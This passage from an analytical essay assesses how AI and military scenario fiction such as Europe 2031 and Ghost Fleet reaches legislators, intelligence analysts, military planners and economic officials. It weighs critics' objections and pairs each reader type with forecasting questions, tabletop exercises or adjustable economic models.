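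The scenario's reach within government is less clear than the excitement suggests. Money.bg's *Europe 2031* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that members of the European Parliament read it. It also reports that the scenario came up in informal British-German discussions, but it attributes this claim to the authors, and a British or German official would need to confirm it.

Nicolás Casares, a Spanish member of the European Parliament, made the clearest statement by an official. ARY News quotes him as saying that some parts of the scenario "can happen", but that he thought the authors were raising the alarm a bit to get attention. This is good evidence for level 1 but doesn't reach level 2, because he was assessing the scenario and not using it to argue for anything.

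The EU's plans to build data centres are not evidence that the Europe 2031 scenario influenced policy. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026) reports that the Commission had proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act a week earlier, with the aim of tripling data centre capacity within five to seven years. The best evidence of influence would be an amendment to that act that its sponsor credits to the scenario.

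### What critics said about it

The main dispute is over American-owned data centres. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe told Schaefer that spending public money on them would give Europe "a false sense of security". He would rather build on what Europe already does well, such as lithography and specialised AI models. Daan Juijn, a co-author, replied that few European firms can build data centres at scale, and that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American-owned ones on its soil.

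This threat is weaker than it sounds, because cutting the power would also cut off the Europeans using the data centres, and the American owners could withdraw their software first. The Commission makes a related point in its own proposal, warning that "sovereign" cloud services from American companies remain exposed to foreign laws and disruption.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, thinks copying the American approach would be unsafe and that the scenario ignores some good news, such as the EU's code of practice for large AI models. Its authors reply that Europe needs leverage before it can do anything about safety. Their explicit warning that advanced AI could lead to human extinction appears in an explainer published with the scenario, not in the story. Chivers is more even-handed in Semafor's *Europe should build AI*, arguing that Europe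 should both build the technology and fear it.

Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe found the portrayal of the Commission unfair, with only "a small drop of truth" in it. The portrayal could matter a lot for the scenario's influence, because a frustrated junior official will recognise herself in the heroine, but her bosses, who could change the policy, are the obstacle in the story. Juijn said that for many people the authors had "said the quiet part out loud", though people who already agreed were presumably the easiest to please.

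Omni's *Fiktiva scenariot ”Europe 2031” sprids i Bryssel* reports that Mike Pearl of the technology site Gizmodo doesn't want dystopian fantasies about AI to affect politics at all and thinks the trend needs to die. It also cites The Guardian's observation that several of the American investments cited as proof of the US lead had already run into trouble.

Other critics don't mind the genre but dislike having only one plot. An equally plausible story could have Europe relax its environmental and labour rules to get data centres and still depend on American AI. In another, losing access to the newest models could hardly matter because cheaper copies follow within months. Legislators who read only *Europe 2031* may not notice that its plot is one of several plausible choices, so giving them a rival plot alongside it would help.

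### Intelligence and forecasting analysts

Analysts have the most time to read and the strictest rules about what they can pass on. Directive 203 requires them to give sources, probabilities and alternatives, and a single story offers too little of the last two. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, and J. Peter Scoblic, who studies how organisations plan for the future, suggested a way round this in their 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article "A Better Crystal Ball".

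One proposal is to combine scenarios with short-term forecasting questions. Analysts imagine several different futures, then work backwards from each to find events that would be early signs of it. They turn these events into precise questions and ask a group of forecasters to estimate probabilities and update them as news comes in. Analysts then use the forecasts to decide which scenarios deserve more attention.

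*Europe 2031* has several events that would work. Here is a question based on the rationing of 2029:

> In 2027, will the US government bring into force a rule that gives customers in at least one EU country less access to American AI models, or to the computing power that runs them, than customers in at least one other foreign country?

The answer is yes only if a US department publishes the rule and it takes effect in that period. Proposals, threats, companies' own decisions, and sanctions on particular people or firms don't count. Neither does a ban on all foreigners, because it has no tiers. Forecasters could use as a precedent the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on AI chips, which put Germany and France in the top tier and Poland and Portugal in a lower one. The Trump administration dropped that rule before companies had to comply.

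Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the world is roughly on the path of *Europe 2031*. She gives the rule a 40% chance in 2027 if it is, and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the answer turns out to be yes, her probability for the scenario should rise to

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 31%

If the answer is no, it should fall to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 7%

The question is useful because its answer would differ between the two futures. A question about whether AI companies will earn more money in 2027 would be almost useless, since they probably will in either case. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend clusters of questions because one is not enough. The analyst could also ask whether the US and China will ban open-source frontier models, and whether the Dutch will stop exporting ASML's older machines to China.

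The evidence for the forecasting half of this method is good. In a tournament that began in 2011, funded by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, Tetlock's team clearly beat its competitors on questions like these. There is much less evidence that adding scenarios leads officials to better decisions. The method also can't help with events that have no early signs.

Some think tanks write the alternatives themselves. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels published five scenarios for advanced AI. Progress plateaus in one and takes off in another, and the other three are about a few dominant companies, an arms race, and diplomacy. This range fits an analyst's rules better than two endings that share the same fast takeoff. But the scenarios have no probabilities attached, so readers can pick the one they find most comfortable, and an official who doesn't want to act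 will presumably pick the plateau. Analysts could reduce this problem by asking the same cluster of questions about all five.

A written scenario also can't react to its reader, but a tabletop exercise can. In the AI Futures Project's exercises, players take the parts of governments, companies and AIs, and each has to respond to what the others do. The exercises are good for finding moves that nobody had thought of, like the lie detector, but they are poor evidence of how likely those moves are, because a dozen players are a tiny sample and the organisers decide where the game starts. They also take a lot of staff time, since ten officials playing for four hours use 40 hours, a full working week. Most reports of their benefits come from the people who run them.

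The AI Futures Project recommends a cheaper test, which it calls "scenario scrutiny". Anyone proposing a policy should write a detailed, plausible scenario in which a government adopts it, and check whether the policy still works. In one such scenario, for the proposal to have American-owned data centres in Europe, an American company opens a huge one in France in 2028. In 2029 Washington tells the company to halve the computing power it sells to Europeans. France threatens to cut the electricity, and the company threatens to withdraw its models, on which French hospitals now depend. The policy's success then depends on which side can withstand a shutdown longer, which isn't apparent from the one-line version of the proposal.

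The obvious weakness is that authors can write a scenario in which their own policy wins. An opponent should probably write every second move.

### Military planners

Armed forces expect officers to keep reading throughout their careers, and that reading already includes fiction. Hsu notes that *Ender's Game* and *Starship Troopers* had been on American military reading lists for years. Planners have to defend weapons, budgets and war plans to colleagues who know the subject well, so they may stop trusting a novelist who makes a technical mistake.

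*Ghost Fleet* has about 400 endnotes (Hsu says more than 400), which cite research on real technologies and interviews with fighter pilots, ship captains, hackers and others. Cole and Singer have since turned their approach into rules. Every technology in the story must already exist or be in development, the story shouldn't be set more than a generation or two in the future, and the authors should show their sources.

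They illustrate the effect of endnotes with a story from the "Tank", the secure room where the Joint Chiefs of Staff meet. An admiral yawned there and explained that *Ghost Fleet* had kept him up at night. It had scared him because one of its disasters affected his own programme and had an endnote to prove it wasn't just imagined. Another admiral said he would look at the book, and that eventually led to an investigation to fix the weakness. This would be level 4, but they name neither the admirals nor the programme, so outsiders can't check the story.

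They also report briefing more than 75 organisations, including the White House, the CIA and NATO, and say that the head of the US Navy shared an early copy with fellow admirals. The Navy named a $3.6 billion programme for uncrewed ships "Ghost Fleet", which they count as a sign of influence. The name is weak evidence, since sailors already used the phrase for old ships in storage.

Cole and Singer sell this method through a company called Useful Fiction, so they have an interest in its success. They cite an academic article in support, but they quote only its suggestion that the novel "may be more effective at converting readers" than ordinary arguments. They also say that Singer has more books on professional military reading lists than any other author, but that count includes his nonfiction and doesn't show which lists have *Ghost Fleet*.

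The best support for their claims comes from Jacobsen, a critic of the novel. Writing for the US Air Force's Air University, he agrees that it had an outsized impact in the defence world and that many commanders told their subordinates to read it. He thinks its greatest contribution may have been to popularise the idea that a war with China was possible and needed preparation.

He also calls *Ghost Fleet* "starkly astrategic". He sees it as a book about gadgets, with most of the characters there to operate them. He thinks the railgun ending reflects a typical American mistake of expecting victories in battle to add up to success in the war. He warns that fiction "smuggles in assumptions" that readers should examine as closely as they would in nonfiction. Cole and Singer say that a useful story shouldn't be one where everything goes to plan and the good guys win. In *Ghost Fleet*, plans go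 wrong, but the good guys still win.

Jacobsen recommends reading several novels for different perspectives, such as *Ghost Fleet* together with *2034*. In *2034*, a 2021 novel by Elliot Ackerman and the retired admiral James Stavridis, American and Chinese leaders blunder into nuclear war.

An older case shows the limits of technical research. In 1914 Arthur Conan Doyle published "Danger!", a short story in which submarines starve Britain by sinking merchant ships. According to Hsu, many British admirals scoffed, and Germany began such attacks the next year. The admirals accepted that a submarine could sink a merchant ship but doubted that a civilised country would do it, so endnotes about submarines would not have changed their minds.

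Armed forces now also commission stories. The British Army paid for *Automated Valor*, a story about land warfare in 20 years' time. It opens in the middle of an attack, with a 24-year-old driving an armoured vehicle. The US Army commissioned graphic novellas to teach soldiers about cyberwarfare. In one of them, *Silent Ruin*, a rival state uses electronic and cyber attacks to cancel out NATO's advantages.

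France went further with Red Team Défense, which the defence ministry's innovation agency announced in 2019 and ran with a Paris university, PSL, until 2023. About ten science-fiction writers and artists invented threats that France might face between 2030 and 2060, such as a pirate nation at sea. Military staff and scientists helped keep the threats plausible. The ministry published some scenarios and kept others secret.

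These commissions prove that armed forces will pay for fiction, a demand not shown for most AI scenarios, but not that the fiction changed any plan. Its effect is especially hard to judge in France, because the scenarios that mattered most to planners are probably secret. The client also chooses the subject, so an army may end up paying for stories about the wars it already expects.

### Economic officials

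Finance ministries and central banks will read a long document if it connects to things they measure. They have to defend their figures to markets and parliaments, so a vivid character is of little use to them. Citrini's memo got replies from economists within days because it gave figures for unemployment and share prices that they could compare with real ones. No film or novel about AI seems to have drawn a similar response from these readers.

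Economic officials need both a way to measure AI's effect on jobs and a picture of where it might lead, but they usually get only one of these from any one person, as the House hearing shows. When Khanna asked the committee's witnesses what to do about jobs, Clark offered only a way to measure the problem. He said the government should start by collecting data from AI companies on how different occupations use their systems, and when Khanna pressed him for other ideas, he repeated that they had to start with data. Beall offered only a picture of the outcome. He said he was worried about a future in which people are "unemployable", and that the promised digital utopia could end in the gulag.

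*Europe 2031* could be more useful to them with a little arithmetic. In the story, Europe's economic growth falls further and further behind America's from 2029, partly because Europeans have only limited access to the best AI. Suppose AI adds a steady two percentage points to annual growth, and Europe gets the same benefits six months late. European output would then be about 1% lower than without the delay. A three-year delay would make it about 6% lower. But in both cases Europe would grow as fast as America once the benefits arrived. For the gap in growth to keep widening, the delay has to get longer, AI's boost to growth has to increase each year, or Europeans have to make less use of the AI they have.

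A ministry can investigate all of these, beginning with how many months cheaper models lag behind the best ones. It can also check Juijn's comparison between public plans and private spending, which doesn't need a plot. He told Science|Business that American cloud companies spend as much on AI data centres in one quarter of 2026 as the €200 billion the Commission wants, mostly from private investors, by 2036.

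The best form for these readers is probably a short scenario with a simple model whose assumptions they can change. They may trust the model's output more than its inputs justify, as some readers of *AI 2027* did. If the scenario is too dramatic, they may also respond to its genre rather than its argument, as Pierre Yared reportedly did with Citrini's memo.

In the table, E marks a cell that rests on at least one documented case or named person's account, and I marks an inference.

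| Reader | Form | Likely benefit | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of government and ministers | A film or short story (E), with a sourced memo for staff (I) | The leader asks a question that staff can answer (E: *WarGames*) | The leader remembers the plot and misses the warning (I) |
| Legislators and their staff | A short dated scenario with characters (E: *Europe 2031*), plus a rival plot (I) | A way to explain a bill (E: the *Matrix* clip) and dates to turn into deadlines (E: one exchange) | One plot hides the alternatives (I) |
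| Intelligence and forecasting analysts | Several scenarios joined to short-term questions (I) | Early signs of which future is coming (I, though the forecasting half has good evidence) | The questions miss what matters, or nobody keeps them up to date (I) |
| Military planners | A researched novel or commissioned story (E), or a tabletop exercise (I) | Attention to a particular weakness (E, but mostly the authors' own account) | Gadgets crowd out strategy (E: Jacobsen's reading of *Ghost Fleet*) |
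| Economic officials | A short scenario with a model they can adjust (I) | A list of things to measure (I) | They dismiss the genre (E: Yared, second-hand) or trust the model too much (I) |
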